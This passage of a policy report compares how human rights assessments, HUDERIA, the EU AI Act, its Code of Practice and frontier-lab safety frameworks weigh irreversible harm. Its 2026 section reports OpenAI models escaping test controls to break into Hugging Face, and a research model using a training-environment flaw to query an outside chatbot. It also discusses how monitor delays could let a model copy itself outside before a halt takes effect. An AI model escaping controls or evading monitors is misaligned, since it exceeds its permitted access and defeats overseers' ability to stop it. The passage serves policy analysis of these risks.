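If the developer had first removed every name and personal detail from the training text, the harm from the weapon would almost certainly be the same, because it depends on the model's knowledge of biology. The harm from the register of religions would change, because nobody could use the register to find anyone without the names and addresses.

The GDPR doesn't apply to data about the dead, and unborn people have no data to process. A controller could record that a leak of genetic data might affect a claimant's future children, but the law doesn't require it to consider later generations in their own right.

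## How do human rights and EU AI Act assessments rank harm that cannot be remedied?

Human rights assessments apply whether or not a system uses personal data. Software that opens a dam's gates may need no data protection impact assessment, but a fault that could drown people threatens their right to life. Many human rights assessments take their idea of severity from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which set out what the UN expects of governments and companies but aren't legally binding. Under the commentary to Principle 14, a company judges a harm's severity by its "scale, scope and irremediable character".

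In a 2012 interpretive guide, the UN human rights office defined scale as how grave the harm is, scope as how many people it affects, and irremediable character as any limit on returning those people to a situation equivalent to the one before the harm. An equally good flat nearby could therefore remedy an eviction, even if the family can never go back to the old one.

The guide counts a harm as severe if it has any one of the three characteristics. A single death qualifies, even though its scope is as small as possible. In an additive score, the low rating for scope would reduce the total.

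### Which harm comes first?

Under Principle 24, reproduced in GlobalNAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, a company that can't address all its harms at once should start with those that are "most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable" and address the others afterwards. This ranking sets the order of work, whereas the AIA's total determines which safeguards a system needs.

The second half of the principle adds time as a factor. Suppose a hospital learns that its software has overcharged 3,000 patients and told one patient with a spreading infection to wait. The hospital can still put both right, but refunds will be just as easy next week, while the patient could lose a leg by tomorrow. A form that covers only how reversible each harm is today would not capture this difference.

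Protecting an option that would otherwise be lost can be a reason to wait or a reason to act quickly. Arrow and Fisher's forest owner could keep both choices open by waiting, but the hospital will lose its chance to prevent a permanent injury if it does nothing.

The principle has no rule for choosing between a very grave harm that will get no worse and a lesser one that will soon be impossible to remedy. Read literally, it would also give priority to a trivial harm, such as a missed concert, if delay made it irremediable, though a sensible company would presumably ignore such cases.

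The ranking is also relative, because under the commentary a company compares each harm with the others it has identified. A company whose worst problem is misprinted letters would rank the misprints first. Nobody could use that ranking to compare the company with another or to decide whether its software needs an outside review. A regulator would need a fixed standard for that, and the AIA's impact levels are an attempt at one.

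Likelihood matters less in a human rights assessment than in a DPIA. The 2012 guide treats severity as the predominant factor, although probability can help to set the order in some circumstances. This protects people from rare but severe harms. But a company that always started with the worst harm it could imagine might spend its whole budget on something that never happens.

### The Council of Europe's method for AI

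The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adapted these ideas for AI in HUDERIA, a risk and impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies. Countries that join the organisation's AI treaty must manage such risks but can use a different method.

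Assessors consider four variables for each possible harm and each affected group:

| Variable | What the assessor considers |
|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, especially for the people most vulnerable to it |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and over what period |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to a similar or equivalent situation, and how much effort this takes |
| Probability | How likely the harm is |

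The first three make up severity. Duration is part of scope, so if a team gives scope a single rating, a harm that lasts one day for a million people could get the same rating as one that lasts forty years for a few hundred.

In HUDERIA, as in Pols and Romijn, reversibility depends partly on the victim, since older people or members of marginalised groups may need more effort to recover from the same harm. A team assessing benefit software should therefore consider separately for each such group how reversible the harm from a wrongly refused claim would be, whereas the AIA has one reversibility answer for the whole system.

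The method has no fixed formula for combining the variables, so a team can use numbers, a matrix or written rules. For human rights, the Council of Europe suggests that any such system take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests paying particular attention to widespread and long-lasting effects on "persons, institutions and the society in general".

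This advice covers damage to institutions, which can last long after the people first affected have recovered or died. The AIA's questions barely address this kind of duration. Assessors may also consider people who will be affected in the future, and the combined effect of several systems that do similar work. For example, if ten agencies each buy software that wrongly refuses a few claims, one claimant may lose several kinds of support at once.

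However, reversibility is defined in terms of restoring affected people to their earlier situation. That definition helps an assessor judge whether a claimant could find another home, but it helps little in judging whether a court system could regain the public's trust.

Under the method, a team also follows a set order in responding to harm. It first tries to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the victims, and it compensates them only when the other options are neither possible nor effective. For example, a benefits office that could prevent wrong refusals by changing its software should do so rather than plan to pay the victims later. Before starting, the team also considers whether AI is appropriate, and it can decide against building the system.

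The Council of Europe's HUDERIA includes a version of Principle 24's point about delay. A team may need to set priorities when, for example, delay could make a harm less reversible. Relative probability as well as severity should then guide the team, so a likely, moderate harm can come before an unlikely, irremediable one more easily than under the UN guide.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) adds questions and examples for the first stage of the assessment. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted them in November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025). The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced their approval by its Committee of Ministers the following February, but the formal decision records only that government representatives "took note" of them.

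One question is how many people a system could affect if it scaled as well as possible. The examples range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to an identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. Because the question isn't scored, an assessor can write down the actual number. A fixed scale would put 50 million and five billion people in the same top category.

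Another question is about the widest timescale on which a system could affect people. Its long-term example is a program that classifies immigration and citizenship applications by risk. Its short-term example, a council chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices, is less convincing, because a tenant who gets the wrong deadline could lose a home and spend years recovering. The committee may have chosen it because each conversation is short, but the question is about how long the effects last.

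### Grading the effort of repair

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, presents a model with a more definite procedure. It bases severity on the gravity of the harm and the effort people need to overcome it and reverse its effects. Duration counts towards gravity, so a refusal that lasts two years is graver than one that lasts two days, even if both take the same paperwork to correct.

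The effort scale has four grades. The lowest covers harms that people overcome without any problem, such as time spent correcting information, and the highest covers harms they may never overcome, such as permanent illness or death. The scale is close to the CNIL's severity scale, except that the CNIL combines gravity and recovery in one rating, while Mantelero grades them separately before combining them in a matrix.

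A matrix is a grid with an agreed result for every pair of grades. It can avoid the problem with adding points because its designer sets each result separately. For example, the designer could rate severity "very high" whenever people may never recover from a grave harm, but "low" for a permanent loss that hardly matters, such as losing a wisdom tooth, which is Sunstein's example.

Mantelero criticises both Canada's points total and an additive index in a 2021 draft of HUDERIA. His own model gives each right a separate result. If benefit software treats men and women equally but wrongly takes away people's income, the good result on discrimination can't offset the bad one on social protection.

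The Catalan data protection authority presented a version of the model in January 2025. According to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), the project team tested it on real cases in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare services. The team concluded that people with a suitable background could complete at least the first round with limited effort and without a long checklist. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, a Croatian translation by Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), has since made the model available to public bodies in Croatia.

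Another team uses similar ingredients but combines them differently. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a questionnaire and a matrix, and try them on a system called LoanLens. The completed matrix, published by MediaLaws (2025), covers nine rights. These are four of its rows, from before the system went into use:

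| Right | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In every row, severity is the average of the other two numbers. Averaging has the same weakness as adding points. The harm to dignity has an intensity of 10, but its severity is only 6 because the assessors thought it would be easy to remedy. A harm with an intensity of 2 that took an effort of 10 to remedy would also have a severity of 6. Under the UN guide, the harm to dignity could count as severe because of its gravity alone.

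The assessors gave the effort of remediation a 2 for all nine rights, from property to the integration of people with disabilities. That may be right for LoanLens, but it means remediation only lowered the severity of each harm and didn't affect their order.

### Reversibility in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. A system with a listed use normally falls under these duties without being scored. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people.

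Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the Annex III list of high-risk uses. A new use must fall within an area already in Annex III, such as education, policing or essential services, and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. Article 7(2) lists the criteria for judging that risk, including whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available (point (i)).

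The point ends with a rule that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission's original 2021 proposal had a similar rule that covered only health and safety. Fundamental rights were added during the negotiations.

For a wrongly refused benefit, Article 7 of the EU AI Act is almost the opposite of how Canadian departments have used the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Canada's immigration department called the impact of its work permit tools reversible partly because applicants could reapply or go to court. Under Article 7, the European Commission couldn't call a refusal easily reversible on those grounds if it had harmed someone's right to social protection.

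Mantelero considers the rule too rigid. Suppose a program locks a claimant out of a public service's online account for ten minutes. If this counts as an adverse impact on a right, the Commission can't treat it as easily reversible, even though the claimant suffers no lasting loss.

The rule may also leave the criterion with little effect. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and under the rule, harm to any of these cannot count as easily reversible. Every serious candidate therefore gets the same answer on that point. Because the criterion covers "the extent" of reversibility, the Commission can still distinguish harms that are difficult to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, but Article 7 has no scale for doing so.

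Some lawyers would object to grading rights violations by how easily people recover from them. Courts traditionally ask whether someone violated a right, and a violation that lasted a day and was fully repaired is still a violation. These lawyers would argue that grading invites organisations to commit the violations that are easiest to repair. But a regulator with limited staff has to examine some systems before others, and knowing that two systems both violate rights doesn't help it decide which to examine first.

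Duration isn't among the Article 7(2) criteria. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act defined a significant risk partly by the duration of its effects, but the final definition of risk covers only the probability and severity of harm. The remaining Article 7(2) criteria include how intense the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out and how much good the system might do. The Commission weighs all the criteria without a formula, so it can give a harm's permanence a lot of weight or very little.

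### What a public body has to assess

Article 7 applies to the Commission, but a benefits office is covered by Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

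The office must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the office will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The list includes neither the reversibility nor the duration of harm. The only period the office has to describe is how long it will use the system. A careful office would still have to consider lasting harm when planning what to do after a wrong refusal, but an office could also write only that claimants may complain.

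The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire, which organisations submit to the national authority with their results. Article 27 does not specify whether the template grades reversibility. An organisation that has already done part of the assessment in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can build on it, and so may reuse its severity scale.

In 2026, amendments to the Act postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III, including benefit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's proposal for these amendments did not change the reversibility clause in Article 7 or the contents of the Article 27 assessment.

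Civil society groups have focused on how organisations carry out the assessment. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing it to a checklist. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls for discussion with affected groups and thorough records of decisions. Such discussion helps assessors judge reversibility, because officials can know how to reissue a payment without knowing what happened to claimants in the months without it.

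Article 27 doesn't apply to AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, where harms can be larger. The operator of a power grid therefore needn't do the rights assessment required of an office that uses AI to sort benefit claims, though other duties for high-risk systems still cover the grid's software.

Under Article 27, an office that finds a risk of irremediable harm can go ahead without the authority's approval. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a proposal for legislators, takes the same approach to public bodies in general. High-risk systems would require expert board review and public participation, but the assessment would end in a report, and the public body would make the final decision. An office might hold back if it had to explain publicly why it was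 accepting permanent harm to claimants.

### One wrong refusal under two methods

Suppose benefit software wrongly refuses a disability claim. The claimant can pay two months' rent from savings and will then be evicted. The office can repair the error today by paying the benefit. The same day, it discovers that the software has recorded 5,000 people's medical conditions incorrectly. Nobody will use these records until next year. Correcting them means contacting every doctor, which will take as much work then as now.

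The office has time to deal with only one problem this month. These are invented ratings on the LoanLens scales, next to the order that Principle 24 would give:

| Problem | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Average | Order under Principle 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 8 | 2 | 5 | First |
| Incorrect records | 5 | 7 | 6 | Second |

If the office ranks the harms by average score, it should start with the records. The refusal scores lower because it is still easy to repair. Two months later, after the eviction, its effort of remediation might be 9 and its average 8.5. The refusal would then top the list, but the office could no longer prevent the worst of the harm. Principle 24 puts the refusal first while a payment can still solve the problem.

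The two methods agree if the assessor rates the refusal by what it could lead to, including eviction. The assessor would then enter 9 for effort on the first day, making the average 8.5. Principle 24 makes assessors more likely to think ahead in this way because it requires a company to consider the consequences of delay.

Likelihood can rank a minor harm above a severe one. In the LoanLens matrix, all nine rights have a likelihood of 1, and each final percentage equals the severity. This would fit a method that multiplies severity by a likelihood from 1 to 10. Suppose the office uses that method before launch. A refusal that ends in eviction has a severity of 8.5 but is rare, so its likelihood is 1 and it scores 8.5%. A confusing letter has an intensity of 2 and an effort to remedy of 1, which gives a severity of 1.5. If such letters are common enough to have a likelihood of 8, they score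 12%, and the office would deal with them before the evictions.

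## How do rules for catastrophic AI risk use irreversibility?

In the last example, confusing letters outranked evictions because the office put every harm on one scale. Rules for catastrophic AI risk mostly avoid this problem because they cover only harms defined in advance as bad enough. Irreversibility can be part of that definition, a separate condition that a risk has to meet, or one factor among several, though some rules don't use it at all.

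### How the EU picks out systemic risks

The EU AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other businesses build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole, and the harm doesn't have to be permanent.

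It does appear in the guidance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way for companies to meet these duties. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
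- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The drafters considered irreversibility, among other factors, when they chose these four systemic risks, but a company doesn't have to show that any of them is irreversible. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes or economic security.

For that search, Samwald and colleagues separate three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act's definition, from six "contributing" ones. One of the six is that a risk may be difficult or impossible to reverse. The others are that it may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, materialise too fast for anyone to respond, set off other risks and chain reactions, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

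The Code lists irreversibility, speed and cascading effects only as contributing factors and gives them no weights. Suppose an AI translation service leads the last 300 speakers of a language to stop teaching it to their children. The loss would be permanent, but it would hardly affect the EU market, so it would probably not count as systemic. A week-long failure of payment systems across Europe could count, even if everyone recovered afterwards.

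The Code treats a risk as hard to reverse if it causes persistent changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to remedy, or that nobody can ever undo. This definition is close to Ruhl's idea of high-resistance irreversibility. It also makes duration part of reversibility, because the changes have to be persistent. A polluted river that takes thirty years to clean and an extinct species both count as hard to reverse, and the Code has no grade to separate them.

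After this stage, the assessment may no longer account for permanence. A company has to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but it can choose the format. One of the Code's examples is a grid of probability ranges against ranges of damage in euros. A permanent loss with no market price might count for little on such a grid.

The company then sets tiers of risk, defined mainly by what the model can do, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must make it acceptable before going ahead. But the Code doesn't make this decision depend on whether the harm would be permanent, so a company can justify its tiers without mentioning whether anyone could repair the harm.

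The Code handles ignorance much better than the AIA does. Canadian departments choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. Samwald and colleagues instead require a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, safeguards that people may get around, and improvements in the model after the assessment. A company that knows little about a model should therefore be more cautious about it.

### Serious incidents

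The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to be irreversible only when it involves critical infrastructure. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The Code sets these deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

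| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The law firm BCLP links the two-day deadline to the Act's own timelines. A death is as irreversible as anything else in the table, but the company has ten days to report it rather than two. The drafters may have wanted the fastest reports for events that affect many people at once.

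If so, requiring irreversibility is an odd way to achieve it. Suppose a model's error shuts down a regional power grid, and engineers expect to restore it within a week. The disruption is reversible, so the two-day deadline doesn't apply. If somebody dies because of the blackout, the company has ten days to report it, and by then the power is probably back. A quick warning is most useful while other grid operators can still prevent the same failure. The UN's Principle 24 gives priority to harm that delay would make irremediable, but the two-day rule applies only after the disruption has become irreversible.

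Two days may also be too short to tell whether the damage is permanent. The Code requires companies to report a disruption if they suspect that their model caused it, but has no similar provision for when they suspect that the disruption is irreversible. Adding "or likely to become irreversible" would address both problems.

An incident is "resolved" once the company has taken measures to put the harm right "if possible" and to reduce the risk from the model. A company can therefore resolve an incident that caused permanent harm by dealing with the remaining risk alone.

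### OpenAI's test of speed or permanence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used irreversibility as part of a gate. The company wrote the framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to watch most closely and what safeguards they need. In the version of April 2025, a capability became a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it created met all five criteria:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI could identify how the harm would come about
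- measurable, so that tests could show how close a model was to causing it
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage
- net new, meaning that people couldn't already do the same with tools from before frontier AI
- instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk met the last criterion if, once the outcome had happened, its severe harms were "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Because of the "or", the harms did not have to be permanent. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in an hour would meet the criterion even if companies repaired everything within two years. An engineered virus that killed people over many months would also meet it if doctors had no treatment. The criterion excluded only harms that were both slow and could be remedied.

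OpenAI used "irremediable" in a slightly different sense from human rights practice, to mean that once something has gone wrong, nobody can stop severe harm from following. If a virus has escaped but a vaccine can still contain it, the outbreak is remediable in this sense, even though nothing can remedy the deaths of the first people it kills. The criterion is therefore mostly about whether there is time to intervene. On this reading, speed and irremediability belong together because both mean that people have no chance to prevent the harm after the initial failure.

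The criterion helped determine which capabilities OpenAI tracked. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category, partly because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities was "potentially irremediable". It also tracked biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It dropped persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs, because it didn't fit the criteria, but didn't specify which one it failed. The last criterion is a likely candidate, since influence tends to work gradually and people can change their minds back, but OpenAI's explanation also refers to its definition of severe harm.

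Once a capability was on the list, permanence no longer had a formal role. OpenAI set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each category based on what a model could do. For example, a model reached Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### What changed in 2026

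In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls around a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the following month that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, partly because an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

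OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and called for stronger safeguards before release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as something the company was building towards and said it was still working on a framework for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It covers a model's progress from research to staff use to public use, with a safety review before each move. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), mentions no test of whether harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. The November document is mainly about safeguards, not how OpenAI chooses which risks to track, so it doesn't directly replace the five criteria, which may still be the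 company's most recent published account of that choice.

The new safeguards are partly a way of keeping mistakes reversible. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a research model used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

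The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, after monitors and staff have noticed the problem and decided what to do. Constantin reported that one set of monitors aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough for a slow intrusion, but it would be too late if a model needed only ten minutes to copy itself to an outside computer, where OpenAI's switch doesn't work.

Releasing a model can be irreversible. A company that offers a model only through its own website can withdraw it, but if people have downloaded the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, the company can't get every copy back. The possible safeguards that Samwald and colleagues list include holding back the parameters at first and widening access gradually. This approach resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping the forest until more is known, and it works even if the company can't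 tell in advance which harms would be permanent.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, described catastrophe with examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, in February. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Its main parts are recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with external review.

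None of these parts is specifically about irreversibility, but a risk report can still discuss it. The influence of irreversibility on Anthropic's decisions therefore probably depends on the arguments in each report. This is more flexible than a fixed criterion, but it makes it harder for an outsider to predict what would stop a release.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Like OpenAI's thresholds, these levels describe what a model can do. A harm doesn't have to be irreversible for the framework to cover it. The edition added a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its tracked categories five months earlier.

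Capability thresholds are easier to apply than a criterion of permanence because a company can test a model's capabilities before release but can't test whether society would recover from an attack. Deciding which capabilities deserve a threshold still requires a judgement about the harm.

### Counting deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines by numerical thresholds. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU Code, uses California's thresholds.

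| Rule | People | Money | Role of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 criteria | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Half of a separate test |

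New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so its figure may now also be 50. Both laws also cover only harm caused in certain ways, such as through weapons of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

OpenAI's 2025 threshold was 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times for money, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. The company said it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A lower threshold covers more cases but can spread a safety team's work over many smaller harms.

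Here is how California's count and a simple test of permanence would treat five invented events, supposing that the law's other conditions were met:

| Event | Meets the count? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys $2 billion of factory equipment, and insurers replace it all within a year | Yes | No |
| A poison that a model helped to design kills 40 people | No | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes the only recordings of a dead language | No | Yes |
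| An engineered virus kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty model causes one fatal accident a week for two years, 104 in all | No, because no single incident is large enough | Yes |

The count measures how many people are harmed. Under a test of permanence alone, one death would qualify as easily as 60, and so would a minor loss such as a wisdom tooth. The count also includes huge disruptions that people eventually repair. These can be terrible while they last, as they are for a family that goes hungry for three months before the economy recovers.

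A count is also easier to check than irreversibility. Officials usually know within weeks whether an attack killed more than 50 people, but they may need decades to learn whether a fishery or a country's trust in its elections will recover. Lawmakers who want a rule that courts can apply therefore have good reason to prefer a count.

The count misses permanent losses that kill few people and have no large monetary cost, such as the language recordings. It includes one kind of permanence, because every death is irreversible, but it treats money lost for a year the same as money lost forever. It also works like a top category, because once an event has killed 51 people, neither further deaths nor the survivors' ability to rebuild changes its legal classification.

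At the thresholds, $1 billion in damage counts as much as about 50 deaths, which is $20 million per death, compared with $10 million under New York's original figures. Any rule that can be met by either deaths or dollars sets a rate of exchange between them, though legislators probably didn't mean either number as the price of a life. Neither law adjusts for permanence, for instance with a lower dollar threshold for damage that can't be repaired.

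OpenAI combined the two approaches by requiring severe harm as well as speed or irremediability. The wisdom tooth fails this test because the harm isn't severe. The language recordings also fail, because permanence can't make up for a low count. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility should make a serious harm count for more, which would need a sliding scale. For example, a rule might set its threshold at $1 billion for repairable damage and $100 million for permanent damage.

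### Vague terms and company discretion

None of these rules gives a precise test of irreversibility. The Code depends on what counts as "extraordinary" effort, and OpenAI's framework depends on which measures count as "feasible". If a cyberattack wrecked thousands of transformers, a company could call the damage reversible because factories can make new ones, while a regulator might call it irreversible because replacing them would take ten years.

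A few worked examples would narrow the disagreement without fixing a number. The CNIL's severity scale gives such examples for harm to individuals. A precise definition might soon be out of date or leave out something important, and a fixed period such as five years would be arbitrary because nobody has much experience of catastrophic harm.

The monitoring project ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's 2025 framework better than the old one but "underspecified". The framework didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so ailabwatch concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". For irreversible harm, this omission matters more than the wording of the criteria, because a company that is 90% sure of a safeguard may reasonably test it in public if it can fix the failures, but not if the first failure is permanent.

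OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model with "critical" risk. It also reported that safety experts were divided over the changes as a whole. Several praised OpenAI for publishing a framework voluntarily.

The provision requires OpenAI to find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. The provision has some logic, since one company's restraint achieves less once anyone can download an equally dangerous model. The same logic makes the first release of such a model very important, because nobody can take it back and every later developer can cite it to justify their own.

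Anthropic also has wide discretion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI valued the new reports for their transparency but noted that they still relied largely on the company's own account. GovAI nevertheless thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company wouldn't follow.

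Under the EU Code, companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify them to the AI Office and describe when that justification would fail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* defends the chapter as the best framework of its kind, while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The AI Office could use these reports to ask if a company had considered whether harm would be permanent, although the Code doesn't require the Office to ask.

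### Harm that builds up slowly

Most of these rules can miss harm that builds up in small steps. California's law counts each incident separately, so the weekly accidents in the table never reach 50 deaths. Robodebt's harm also built up over several years, and no single day's count would have shown a disaster.

OpenAI's 2025 criteria had a similar gap. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework covered only specific, named and measurable threats that met all five criteria. A gradual harm can fail to qualify as measurable because no test of a model predicts it, and as irremediable because people could still correct it at any given moment.

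Part of the difficulty is deciding when to assess whether a remedy is feasible. Suppose a country's hospitals come to rely on AI for diagnosis, and medical schools stop teaching doctors to do it unaided. In the third year, the schools could bring the training back. By the thirtieth, most of the people who could teach it have retired. An assessor in the third year will find the problem remediable, and perhaps nobody will check again until it no longer is. Some researchers think many changes of this kind could together produce a civilizational outcome.

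OpenAI said other measures were better suited to persuasion. It pointed to its bans on political manipulation, its investigations of misuse and its support for laws on labelling AI content, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. This is a fair point about a slow harm with many causes, because delaying one model may do little to prevent it. People also have more time to notice such a harm and respond. The framework had a second list, "Research Categories", for dangers that didn't yet meet the criteria, but persuasion wasn't on that list either.

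OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a different document, its governance framework, which includes harmful manipulation as the EU Code requires. The company calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. That may be right for a gradual harm, provided the monitoring continues for long enough and someone compares the results over years.

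Others have worried that the EU's approach focuses too much on dramatic risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that the first draft of the Code might lead companies to neglect systemic risks with better evidence behind them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that the final version still leaves fundamental rights off its fixed list of risks.

The Code still covers slow harm more broadly than the other rules do. Its examples for the open-ended search include damage to public mental health and the concentration of power, neither of which has to happen in a single incident. A signatory could add the hospitals' dependence on AI and describe it as difficult to reverse, but the company that sells the diagnostic model would decide whether to add it.

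## Could these scores register an irreversible civilizational outcome?

Canada's AIA starts with a decision about one applicant, whereas rules for catastrophic AI risk start with harms that someone has already judged enormous. An official who answers "Irreversible" on the AIA doesn't have to specify how much anyone would lose. To test whether that answer could identify a loss to all of humanity, we need a definition of such a loss and an example of a system that might contribute to one.

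### Extinction, collapse and lock-in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly each of them would suffer. Bostrom's grid has six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

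The last cell holds existential risks, which could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The AIA's reversibility question roughly separates the two columns, since people can recover from a theft or a recession. It doesn't separate the rows, because a fatal crash, a genocide and human extinction would all be rated "Irreversible".

Bostrom later added a "transgenerational" scope. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses ageing to explain why. Ageing kills everyone, so it is global and terminal, but humanity continues because new people are born. An assessor who considers only whether each affected person recovers would rate ageing and extinction the same.

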